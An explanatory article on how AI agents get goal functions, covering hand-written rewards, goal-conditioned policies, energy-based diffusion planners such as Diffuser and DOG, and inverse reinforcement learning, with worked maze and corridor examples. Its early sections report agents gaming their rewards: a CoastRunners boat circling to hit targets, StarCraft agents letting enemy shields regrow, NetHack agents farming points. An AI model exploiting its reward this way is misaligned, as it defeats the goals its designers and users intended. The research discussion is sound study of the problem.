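# Learning an Agent's Goal Function from Data Instead of Writing It by Hand

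## What a goal function is and how agents are usually given one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. To choose, it needs some measure of success, a rule for judging which outcomes are better. In most working systems, a person supplies this measure, either by writing a formula that rewards the agent for good behaviour or by naming a target for it to reach. Since about 2000, researchers have also looked for ways to learn the measure from data, such as recordings of people doing the task or people's judgments of what an agent has done.

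A goal function is any function that scores states, actions or whole courses of behaviour by how well they meet a goal. The best-known kind is the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) considered this both a strength, because it makes the theory general, and a weakness, because it defers the question of what makes a reward good.

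### A robot in a maze

Suppose a robot is in a maze of five by five cells. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and the exit is in the top-right cell. The **state** describes the situation at one moment. Here it is the robot's position (x, y), so the robot starts at (1, 1) and the exit is at (5, 5). The **actions** are a step up, down, left or right, and a step into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A **policy** is the rule, often random, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state. A **trajectory** is the resulting sequence of states, or of states and actions.

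A **reward function** gives a number at each step. Let it pay 1 for the step that enters the exit and 0 for every other step. The **return** is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that gets out in eight steps, the fewest possible, earns 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. One that takes twelve steps earns 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. So the robot learns to take fewer steps, although the reward itself does not depend on speed. Because a policy or a maze may involve chance, the agent maximises its average return. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state and the reward together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

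Much of the field assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines this hypothesis. Even if it is true and a suitable reward exists for every goal, somebody still has to find that reward.

### Writing the reward by hand

For the maze this takes one line of code. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how much more work it can take, using several well-known systems as examples. The developers of the Go program AlphaGo gave it a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. They had to adopt a special set of rules, because the ordinary ones do not always determine the winner in a way a program can compute. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's developers added up many signals from the game, with weights chosen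 by Dota experts. When they rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony's developers first rewarded their racing agent for progress around the track. If the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a crash, so the developers added a reward for overtaking. Much of reward design consists of watching what the agent does, seeing what the formula left out, and amending it.

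Sometimes the omission is worse. The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei's team used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course in the normal way.

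The agent therefore did well by the formula. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the fault as a confusion of two kinds of goal, because the targets were a means to racing well but were rewarded as if they were the end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reproduces the problem on a small grid, where a boat gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The boat can collect this reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth on one tile without ever completing a lap. A reward computed as the change in a single measure of position would prevent this, since stepping back would cancel the reward for stepping forward.

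Ten years later, the problem is still common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, and several resemble the boat example. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy, including its shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and shot at them again instead of destroying them. In a 2021 contest on the dungeon game NetHack, where the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back up, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Rewarding points was still a reasonable choice there, because an agent completes the game so rarely that it would learn nothing from a reward for completion alone.

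A formula that rewards only the real aim often gives the agent too little feedback to learn from, but each extra reward is one more thing the agent can exploit. Testing helps less than one would hope, because designers test in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) bases its method on this limitation. A designer checks that the reward works in a handful of training scenarios, and then the agent meets a new kind of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

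### Passing the goal in as a target

With the other usual method, **goal conditioning**, developers don't have to write a new reward for every task. They train a policy that takes a goal, usually a target state, as an extra input. A single training run teaches the maze robot to reach any of the 25 cells, such as the exit when given (5, 5) or the top-left corner when given (1, 5).

There is still a reward underneath, but it has the same simple form for every target. Jain and Ravanbakhsh (2024), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion*, give the usual version:

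r(s, a, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the goal, δ is a tolerance, and φ picks out the part of the state that matters. If a robot arm has to push a block to a certain spot, the state includes the position and speed of every joint, but φ keeps only the block's coordinates. The designer only has to choose φ and δ.

A reward given only at the target makes training harder. A robot that moves at random gets no reward until it happens to reach the target, so it has to explore a great deal. Jain and Ravanbakhsh note that this can be impractical and often unsafe outside a simulator. The alternative is to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Many methods of this kind estimate the future return of each action, but during training the policy tends to propose actions that are not in the recordings. The estimates for those actions are unreliable and the errors compound, especially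 when the reward is nearly always zero.

Goal conditioning also limits what a person can ask for. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Toward Open-Ended Embodied Tasks Solving* that if you train a robot to go anywhere in the world, you cannot afterwards ask it to keep away from somewhere. Suppose the centre of the maze, (3, 3), is on fire. "Stay away from (3, 3)" is not a cell, so the user cannot give it as a goal. The user could name one of the other 24 cells, but the robot might walk through the fire on its way there. The user also cannot ask the robot to "go left, at any height". Any of the five cells with x = 1 would do, but the policy accepts only one cell as a goal, so a robot already at the bottom may climb to (1, 5) unnecessarily. Engineers could add another input that means "avoid", but only if they thought of it before training.

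Both requests are easy to state as functions of a whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues write them as a **goal energy**, for which lower values are better. In the maze, summing over the steps of the trajectory:

- go left at any height: g = Σ x
- stay away from (3, 3): g = −Σ [(x − 3)² + (y − 3)²]

Adding the two formulas combines the goals. The second formula, however, gives its best score to the robot that stays as far from the fire as possible. Ten steps at (1, 1) score −80, while ten steps at (3, 4), next to the fire but not in it, score −10. A robot that followed this formula would therefore stay in a corner, but a person who says "keep away from the fire" probably means something milder. Goal energies let people specify more kinds of goals, but somebody still has to write them as carefully as a reward.

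### Energy, probability and the score

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy arrangement than in a high-energy one. An **energy-based model** turns any function E into probabilities by the same rule:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The item x can be a number, a picture or a whole trajectory. Z is the sum (or integral) of exp(−E(x)) over every possible x, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z is usually infeasible. Even the small maze has 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of twenty steps.

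The **score** is the gradient of the log probability with respect to x. It is useful largely because computing it doesn't require Z. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on x, the log Z term disappears when we differentiate, so the score is −∇E(x). It points towards more likely items, which have lower energy.

For example, suppose x is the position along a straight corridor and E(x) = (x − 2)²/2. The energy is 0 at x = 2 and 4.5 at x = 5, so the model makes position 2 about 90 times as likely as position 5. The probabilities form a bell curve around 2. The score is 2 − x, which is −3 at x = 5 (a strong push to the left), 2 at x = 0 (a push to the right), and zero at x = 2.

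Suppose these probabilities describe where robots in the corridor tend to be, and somebody wants this one nearer to 4. They can add a goal energy (x − 4)²/2. The total energy is then (x − 3)² + 1, and its score is 6 − 2x, the sum of the separate scores 2 − x and 4 − x. The robot now tends towards 3, a compromise between 2 and 4. Adding energies multiplies the corresponding probabilities, so Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, can treat a new task as a new sum of existing parts. They warn that separately trained energies have no common unit, so somebody must choose the weights. In the corridor, for example, tripling the goal energy moves the peak from 3 to 3.5.

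### How a diffusion model learns the score

In the corridor example, we started with the energy and derived the score from it. Real data don't come with a known energy, so a **diffusion model**, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, learns the score directly from examples.

In training, a computer takes an example, adds random noise of some strength σ, and has a neural network predict the noise from the noisy version. It repeats this over many examples and many strengths, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. The best possible prediction turns out to be the score of the noisy data multiplied by −σ, so a network that has learned to spot noise has learned the score as well. In the simplest version, removing the noise then follows one formula:

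best guess of the clean item = noisy item + σ² × score of the noisy data

We can check this with the corridor example. Suppose the clean positions follow the bell curve around 2, and we add noise with σ = 1. The noisy positions then follow a wider bell curve whose score is (2 − x)/2. A noisy reading of 5 has a score of −1.5, so the best guess of the true position is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. This is halfway between the reading and the centre, which makes sense because the noise and the natural spread are equally large.

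To generate a new item, the computer starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels, using the score at each level to move the sample slightly towards more likely data. If the items are trajectories through the maze, it starts with randomly scattered positions, and the steps gradually pull them into a path along the corridors. **Guidance** means adding the gradient of another function at every step, so that the sample also moves towards higher values of that function. This function can be a goal energy with its sign reversed, so that the sample moves towards lower energy. Dai and Du point out that the usual way of doing this is only approximate. Adding noise to a product of two distributions gives a different result from multiplying the two noisy distributions, so guided samples slightly miss the intended combination unless the sampler makes extra corrections.

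A trained diffusion model produces an arrow at each point, and an energy can be recovered from those arrows only if they form a **conservative field**, meaning a vector field that is the gradient of a single scalar function. The corridor's 2 − x is conservative. The field (−y, x) on a plane is not, because its arrows run anticlockwise around the origin. Someone who followed them round a full circle would climb all the way and finish at the starting height, which is impossible. Dai and Du note that ordinary diffusion training does not force the network's arrows to be conservative. Developers can instead build a network that outputs the energy and then differentiate it. This takes an extra pass of computation and so far has given samples of comparable quality, no better, but it lets developers compare the energies of two samples directly.

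### Soft Q-functions

A reward rates only one step, but to act well, an agent also has to know where that step leads. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Two steps from the maze exit, a step towards it has a Q-value of 0.9 and a step away has 0.73, even though both earn a reward of zero.

The **soft Q-function** is the version for an agent that also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A temperature λ sets the size of the bonus. Dai and Du give three equations that fit together:

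Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

V is the **soft value**, a softened maximum over the actions. The policy π makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). This is the energy-based model again, with −Q as the energy and V normalizing the probabilities as Z does. If the robot is at a junction where the two ways have soft Q-values of 0.9 and 0.7, it takes the better way 55 percent of the time at a temperature λ of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.1. At the lower temperature, V is 0.913, slightly above the larger Q-value because V includes a bonus for the remaining randomness. As λ approaches zero, the robot always takes the better way.

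The bonus keeps an agent trying alternatives while it learns. It also matters when an agent learns from people, who seldom act perfectly, because a policy that gives every action some probability can allow for their mistakes.

### What can happen, what is good, and what to do

It is easy to confuse an agent's model, goal function and policy. The model describes what can happen, including where the walls are and what each action does. The policy depends on both the model and the goal function. People can write any of the three by hand or learn it from data. For the model, an engineer can draw the floor plan or let the robot map the maze by wandering. For the policy, the engineer can program the robot to follow the left wall or train it to find the exit. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) observes that researchers routinely let agents learn policies and models of the environment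 while treating the reward as given and fixed. It proposes that the reward is also a good place to store what an agent has learned.

Dai and Du's energy for a whole trajectory separates these parts. It sums one term for the dynamics, one for habitual behaviour, and others for the rewards along the way and the goal at the end. Each term can come from a different source. In practice the parts can be hard to separate. A diffusion model trained on recorded walks through the maze learns both the walls and the walkers' habits, so it treats a corridor nobody ever used much like a wall. A Q-function mixes the goal with the dynamics, so blocking one passage changes many Q-values even though the reward for reaching the exit stays the same.

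Clark and Amodei ended their account of the boat by suggesting ways to avoid hand-written rewards, including human demonstrations, human feedback and a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. They warned that an inferred reward could be faulty too. Research on where the goal should come from, some of it older than their post, takes roughly four approaches. The first is to train a model without any goal and let the user supply an energy function afterwards, as Wang and colleagues do. The second is to infer the goal from demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The third is to learn the goal function from people's judgements of behaviour, or to draw it from models already trained on language, images and video. In the fourth, some researchers would have the agent produce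 its own goals, or have a computer search for them. Singh and colleagues did such a search, testing 3,240 candidate rewards against a separate measure of fitness that they had chosen themselves.

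## Training without a goal and supplying an energy function afterwards

The maze robot can learn where the walls are and what its actions do before anyone tells it where to go. Some researchers therefore train a generative model on recorded behaviour, without rewards or targets. The user states the goal only when the robot is about to act, as a function that rates whole trajectories.

The main argument for this method is that the user can read, change and combine such goals. When a policy learns its goal during training, the goal is spread over millions of network weights, where it is hard to check. A goal energy is often a single line. The user can read it before the robot moves and test it on a few invented trajectories to see which get the lowest energy. If the line is wrong, the user edits it and the robot plans again without retraining. The user can also combine two goals by adding their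 energies. Dai and Du quantify the benefit for a task with K conditions, each of which can take M values. A single model has to train on enough of the M^K combinations, while separately learned parts only have to cover the K × M individual values. With five conditions of four values each, that is 20 cases instead of 1,024. The recordings also need no labels, so data collected for one purpose can serve another.

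### Diffuser

The method needs a model that can accept a new function after training. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) showed that a diffusion model of trajectories can do this. Engineers would often train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use a standard optimiser with it to search for the best sequence of actions. The optimiser often found sequences that the network wrongly predicted to be excellent. To avoid this, Janner and colleagues drew plans from a model of whole trajectories, so that the plans would stay close to trajectories in the data.

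The planner, Diffuser, represents a trajectory as a table in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. It denoises all the columns together, because a robot's next step depends on where it has to end up. Each denoising step compares only neighbouring columns, but after many steps the whole plan becomes consistent. Diffuser can therefore join familiar pieces in new ways. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed.

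To bring in a goal, Diffuser samples from a product:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × h(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, p is the trained model, and h is a function that the user can change from task to task. For a reward, h is the exponential of the summed rewards, so the energy is the negative of the return. For a target state, h is zero for every trajectory that misses the target. In practice, the planner overwrites the relevant columns after each denoising step. In the maze, it would set the first position to (1, 1) and the last to (5, 5), and the model would fill in a path between them. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, observes where it is, and plans again.

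Janner and colleagues tested this flexibility with a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They trained one Diffuser model and changed only h between tasks. When the task was to build the tallest possible tower, Diffuser scored 58.7 out of 100, against 24.4 for CQL, a method that learns a Q-function from recordings. When the blocks had to be stacked in a specified order, Diffuser scored 45.6 and CQL scored zero.

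For its reward tasks, though, Diffuser uses a second network, trained on trajectories with recorded rewards to predict the return. The gradient of this prediction steers the plan. Diffuser therefore does learn a goal function, but from rewards that somebody's formula had already produced.

### DOG, step by step

Wang and colleagues removed the recorded rewards. The first of two stages in their system, Diffusion for Open-ended Goals (DOG), trains a diffusion model to generate the next T states from the current one. The model is given no actions, rewards or goals. Without guidance, it produces the kinds of path that occur in the recordings.

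In the second stage, the user supplies a goal energy g, which can be any differentiable function of the planned states. The two maze goals from the previous section are examples: "go left at any height" is a partial goal, because it leaves y free, and "stay away from (3, 3)" is a negative goal. For a robot at position (xₜ, yₜ), Wang and colleagues also give formulas for two other kinds:

- Sequence goal, "follow the path (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ)": g = Σ [(xₜ − x̂ₜ)² + (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]
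- Hybrid goal: g = η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + …, with weights η that the user chooses

DOG then denoises a random plan, and at each noise level n it adds a push towards lower g:

τₙ₋₁ = (1 + βₙ/2) τₙ + βₙ × score(τₙ) + √βₙ × ε − η ∇g(τ̂₀)

The first three terms are ordinary denoising, with step size βₙ and fresh random noise ε. The last term is the guidance, and η sets its strength. The guidance uses τ̂₀, an estimate of the clean plan, because early in the process τₙ is a random scatter of points whose distance from the goal means little. *ChronoForest* (2026), a later diffusion planner, also applies its guidance to a denoised estimate of the trajectory.

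For this estimate, the DOG paper prints the formula for adding noise to a trajectory. The standard estimate reverses that formula. If the noisy plan is τₙ = √ᾱ τ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows, then

τ̂₀ = (τₙ − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ

The direction of the push can depend on whether the energy function scores the noisy reading or the clean estimate. In the corridor example, positions cluster around 2, and a noisy reading of 5 gave a best guess of 3.5. Suppose the user wants the robot at 4. The reading puts the robot too far right, but the clean estimate puts it too far left, so the guidance should push it right. The push is 0.25, half the distance from the estimate to the target, because the estimate moves only half as much as the reading. An exact calculation, which averages over all the clean positions that could have produced the reading, gives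 about 0.17, so this kind of guidance is an approximation even when the network is perfect.

The finished plan is a list of states, so DOG uses a separate network, the executor, to turn it into actions. The executor takes the current state and a state a little further along the plan and returns an action. To train it, Wang and colleagues pick two states from the same recording, up to a set number of steps apart, and have the network predict the action recorded at the earlier one. Because the executor can target a state several steps ahead, the robot can follow one plan for a while before making another. The executor is itself a small goal-conditioned policy, so DOG still uses goal conditioning for short movements, where a target state is all the robot needs, and uses the energy for everything else.

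### How the data and the goal combine

As in the corridor, a guided plan is a compromise between the user's goal and the recorded behaviour. A second example shows how far the compromise can fall short. Suppose the robots in the recordings end up at positions x that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The user wants the robot to end at 3 and supplies g = (x − 3)²/2. The guided distribution is proportional to

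exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(x − 3)²/2)

The two exponents add up to −(x − 1.5)² plus a constant, so the result is N(1.5, 1/2). The robot tends to stop halfway to 3. Its chance of ending within half a unit of 3 rises from 0.6 percent to about 8 percent, a large improvement but still a poor result for someone who wanted the robot at 3.

The user can increase the weight η. The mean is 3η/(1 + η) and the variance is 1/(1 + η), so a weight of 9 gives a mean of 2.7 and a 73 percent chance of ending within half a unit of 3. However, only about one recorded robot in 300 went beyond 2.7, so the network had few examples of what is possible there, and the plan may be unrealistic. Staying close to the data helps the robot avoid impossible plans, but it also keeps the robot to recorded habits that the user may not want.

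Now suppose the user wants the robot to keep away from 3 and simply reverses the sign of g. The total energy becomes

x²/2 − (x − 3)²/2 = 3x − 4.5

This falls without limit as x becomes more negative, so the probabilities grow without limit and no constant Z can make them add up to one. The score is −3 everywhere, which pushes the robot left forever. A smaller weight restores a proper distribution, but the robot may still end up somewhere senseless. With a weight of 0.9, the result is N(−27, 10), so a robot that should have avoided position 3 heads for −27. Dai and Du give the general condition for two bell curves. If the data have variance σ₁² and the curve to avoid has variance σ₂², the reversed goal with weight α gives a proper distribution only if ασ₁² < σ₂².

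The formula for "stay away from (3, 3)" has the same defect, which is why it sends the maze robot into a corner. For their own experiment, Wang and colleagues used a bounded form:

g = −|x − x₀| if |x − x₀| < 1, and 0 otherwise

The gradient pushes the robot away from the forbidden point x₀ within a radius of 1 and is zero beyond it. In the example, about 2 percent of recorded endpoints lie within 1 of position 3, so the goal affects only those, which is much closer to what "keep away" means. However, the energy drops to −1 at the edge of the forbidden zone and then jumps back to 0, so the lowest-energy positions lie just inside the zone. The jump doesn't affect a sampler that follows gradients, but a program that compared finished plans by their energy would rank plans that go just inside the zone as best. Using 1 − |x − x₀| inside the radius gives the same gradient without the jump.

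Adding energies also has a definite logical meaning, which is "and". Suppose either side of the maze will do, so the user wants x = 1 or x = 5. The sum (x − 1)² + (x − 5)² is lowest at x = 3, the one column equally far from both. Dai and Du give the energy for "or", a soft minimum:

E = −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂))

This is low wherever either energy is low. For "not", they subtract an energy, but only relative to some other set, as in "inside the maze and not in the fire", for the reason the bell curves illustrate. They also warn that a sum of energies satisfies every requirement only when the requirements are compatible. If the requirements conflict, the planner still returns a compromise, and the user can't tell from the plan that it met neither goal.

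### What DOG did in tests

Wang and colleagues first used a five-by-five maze without inner walls and a million steps of recorded movement. The endpoints scattered over the whole map when the model ran without guidance. With guidance, the same model could, depending on the goal, go to a chosen point, go to a chosen x at any height, travel a longer or shorter distance, head for the bottom-right corner, or reach a target while avoiding a fire that was absent in training. The paper plots the paths and endpoints of 100 runs for each goal. The plots clearly show that the energy changes the behaviour, but without success rates it is hard to say how reliably.

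The next test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. From the same starting state, four energies made it go faster, slower, higher or lower. Each energy is the robot's forward velocity or height, with a plus or minus sign. A third test used a simulated hand with 24 joints in front of a closed door, and data that people had collected to teach the hand to open it. DOG produced plans to open the door, to open it to a given angle and to keep it shut. Keeping it shut is probably the easiest of these, since the door starts closed in the data.

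Wang and colleagues measured performance on the three simulated running robots in D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Scores range from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

| | Diffuser | AdaptDiffuser | DOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all nine datasets | 77.5 | 83.40 | 82.89 |
| Average over the mixed-quality datasets | 83.50 | 87.60 | 89.67 |

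DOG, trained without rewards, roughly matches AdaptDiffuser, a version of Diffuser that improves itself by training on its own best plans. But DOG was given a hand-written speed term as its goal at run time, and the benchmark mostly rewards running fast. The result shows that a person who knows the goal can supply it after training with little loss in performance, but not that DOG inferred the goal.

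DOG's lead on mixed data also comes mainly from one robot, HalfCheetah, where it scored 98.7 against 89.6 on one dataset and 43.9 against 38.3 on another. On the other two robots, the systems score within about two points of each other. Each score is an average of only five runs.

DOG's individual scores also depended heavily on the recordings. When the HalfCheetah data contained only mediocre running, DOG scored 41.0, slightly below the 42.6 of a program that copied the data. When the data mixed mediocre with expert running, copying scored 55.2 and DOG scored 98.7. The speed term could select fast running where the recordings contained it. Hopper is a partial exception, because DOG scored 83.8 on mediocre data, compared with 52.9 for copying.

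### Who writes the energy

The door task requires a differentiable function of 39 sensor readings, which most users cannot write, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write it. Their prompt described the robot, the meaning of each reading and the goal in plain words, and included three worked examples. They tried three requests: open the door as wide as possible, keep it closed, and grasp the handle. They report that GPT-4 turned the requests into suitable functions, with one query per task.

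The worked examples in the prompt show how easily a person can get such a function wrong. One uses a car's average forward velocity as the energy for the goal "move faster". The planner minimises g, so this energy would make the car slow down or reverse. As printed, the code for finding the shortest path selects the first two time steps instead of the first two coordinates, so it measures only the start of the path. Anyone who reads the code carefully can see both mistakes, which supports the claim that users can check goals of this kind but also suggests that they often won't.

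Later work has automated more of this step. In *VLS* (2026), a model trained on both images and text identifies the relevant objects in a scene, splits the task into stages and writes a differentiable reward function for each stage. The gradients of these functions then steer a pretrained robot policy. Language models similarly write reward code for ordinary reinforcement learning. The user no longer writes the formula but still has to specify the task, and the function depends on how the language model interprets the request.

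Wang and colleagues name two main limits of DOG. The first is that somebody has to supply g. They write that "future work should consider removing the method's dependence on humans", and suggest that g could be a neural network such as a classifier. The second is that DOG may fail at any goal it cannot reach by recombining transitions from its training data, which they compare to asking an ordinary person to build a helicopter. Reaching a wider range of goals therefore requires more varied training data, however well the user writes the energy function.

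The recorded behaviour was also goal-directed. The people who collected the door data were trying to open the door, and the D4RL robots had been trained with a reward for running before they were recorded. DOG trains without a stated goal, but it learns from this behaviour, and its sampler defaults to it wherever g is weak.

### Choosing among plans instead of steering them

Later experiments cast doubt on guidance itself. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on DOG, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models, varying one design choice at a time. They compared guidance with the simpler procedure of generating several plans without guidance, rating each with a trained critic, and carrying out the best. The simpler procedure did best overall. It fell slightly behind only on a simulated kitchen task, where a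 planner trained with the desired return as an extra input did best.

Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works when the recordings already contain many near-optimal runs, which is true of the maze data but not the kitchen data. The bell-curve example fits this explanation. If recorded endpoints follow N(0, 1) and the user wants 3, a batch of 50 unguided plans has only about a 26 percent chance of containing one within half a unit of the target. If the recorded endpoints centred on 3, nearly every batch would contain several. Selection would also suit a hand-written goal energy, because the planner only has to compute g, not its gradient. The user could then specify goals that are hard to differentiate, such as the number of objects on the table.

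DOG plans states and works out the actions separately, and this beat planning both together on the harder robots. On the running tasks, however, the best method was a diffusion policy, which generates the next action directly without a plan. DOG's averages therefore come from tasks where planning adds little. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists further weaknesses of guided planners, including heavy computation and plans that drift away from the data.

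### Planning as Descent

*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, December 2025) uses a learned energy function in place of a separate planner. It trains a network to give low energy to future trajectories that are physically plausible and reach a given target state. To plan, the robot starts with random trajectories and adjusts them to lower their energy.

The training data need no rewards, because the method relabels them in hindsight. It picks a later state from a recording and treats it as the goal, since the robot did reach it. It then adds noise to the recorded path, has the network improve the path by following the energy gradient, and adjusts the network so that the result comes closer to the original. When the trained robot acts, it improves 768 random candidate paths in two gradient steps each, keeps the five with the lowest energy, and picks one of these, favouring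 paths that reach the goal sooner. A separate network supplies the actions. Training and acting both follow the gradient towards lower energy, so the energy function is trained for the way it is used.

Vélez García and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that moves a cube, because they considered D4RL largely saturated by 2025. Trained on a narrow set of expert recordings, their planner succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best earlier method. With noisy and often clumsy recordings, it succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the best earlier method. It was also faster when trained on the noisy data, averaging 63 steps instead of 78. When the robot planned only every fourth step, success fell to 90 percent with noisy training data and to 64 percent with expert data. Variety in the recordings seems to have mattered more than skill,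 as Wang and colleagues also said of their own method. The tests covered only one simulated cube, and the planner received exact positions instead of camera images.

Here the learned energy function indicates whether a trajectory leads to the target, but the user still names the target. The user has less freedom than with DOG, because the goal has to be a complete state. The user also could not easily add "stay away from (3, 3)", because the planner works on learned codes for the states, and a formula written in coordinates does not apply to those codes directly.

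### Whether later planners learn the goal

Several other planners combine learned and hand-written energies. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) allows a general energy function as the guide, and suggests either the expected future reward or the squared distance from a target. In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (2024), the planner learns an energy from solved problems, so that successful paths among the obstacles have the lowest values. It was trained on mazes with six obstacles. It then found collision-free paths in mazes with more obstacles, without further training, by adding the energies for different groups of obstacles. The planner learned how to get around obstacles, but the user still set the start and the destination.

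Two planners from 2026 do learn a term for how good an outcome is. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) steers with a reward function and a dynamics model, both learned from recorded data. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers with three energies, one of which is the predicted return with its sign reversed, and then uses that same energy to choose among the finished plans. As in Diffuser, these terms are learned from recordings that include rewards, so they estimate a goal function that somebody had already written. This is useful when the formula is unavailable or slow to compute, but it doesn't explain where a goal could come from if nobody had written one.

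*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) comes closer to learning a new goal. It trains a diffusion model on trajectories, each paired with a list of numbers that describes its task, and then freezes the model. Given a few demonstrations of an unfamiliar task, the computer searches for the list of numbers that makes the frozen model reproduce them, so nobody has to write a formula for the new task. However, the training data included task labels, and the result is an input to one particular model rather than an energy that a user could read or add to another energy. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) learns an explicit energy from demonstrations and also uses it as a reward signal.

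Dai and Du explain why planners and inverse reinforcement learning methods look so similar. Both use the same model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its plausibility times the exponential of its return. A planner starts with the reward and draws trajectories from the model, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with trajectories and infers the reward.

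## Inferring the goal from demonstrations

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of **inverse reinforcement learning**, which is to find a reward that explains an expert's recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested two uses: teaching a machine a skill by example, and working out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

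### Why not simply copy the expert

A simpler method, **behavioural cloning**, trains a policy to repeat the expert's action in each state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for learning the reward instead, because all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the maze, a policy needs an action for each of the 25 cells, but the reward is a single rule that gives 1 for entering the exit. If somebody moves a wall, several of the 25 actions are wrong and a robot that copies them gets stuck. The reward is still right, so a robot that has learned it can work out a new route.

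Abbeel and Ng use highway driving as an example. A driver weighs speed against following distance, the nearness of pedestrians, the number of lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. Replaying a recorded drive would not work, because the traffic is different each time. In their method, a person demonstrates the driving, and a computer uses the demonstration to look for the weights.

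Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which somebody still has to choose, such as whether a car has just hit another. For given weights, a policy's return then depends only on its average total for each feature. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights favours the expert over all the policies found by more than a small amount ε. Some mixture of these policies then performs within ε of the expert under any permitted weights, including the true ones.

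This guarantee doesn't require the computer to find the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not find them. The guarantee is enough for somebody who only wants a competent driver, but anyone who wants to read the goal or use it in another car needs the true weights.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many policies can match the expert's average features, and many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the most random distribution over trajectories that has the expert's average features, so that the model adds no preference beyond what those averages require.

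Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f̃ the expert's average. We want the probabilities P(τ) that maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. With a multiplier θ for each feature and another, μ, for the total, setting the derivative to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and θ·f(τ) is the undiscounted return of trajectory τ. Raising a trajectory's return by 1 makes it e (about 2.7) times as likely. This is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative return, so inferring a reward from demonstrations means fitting an energy function to data.

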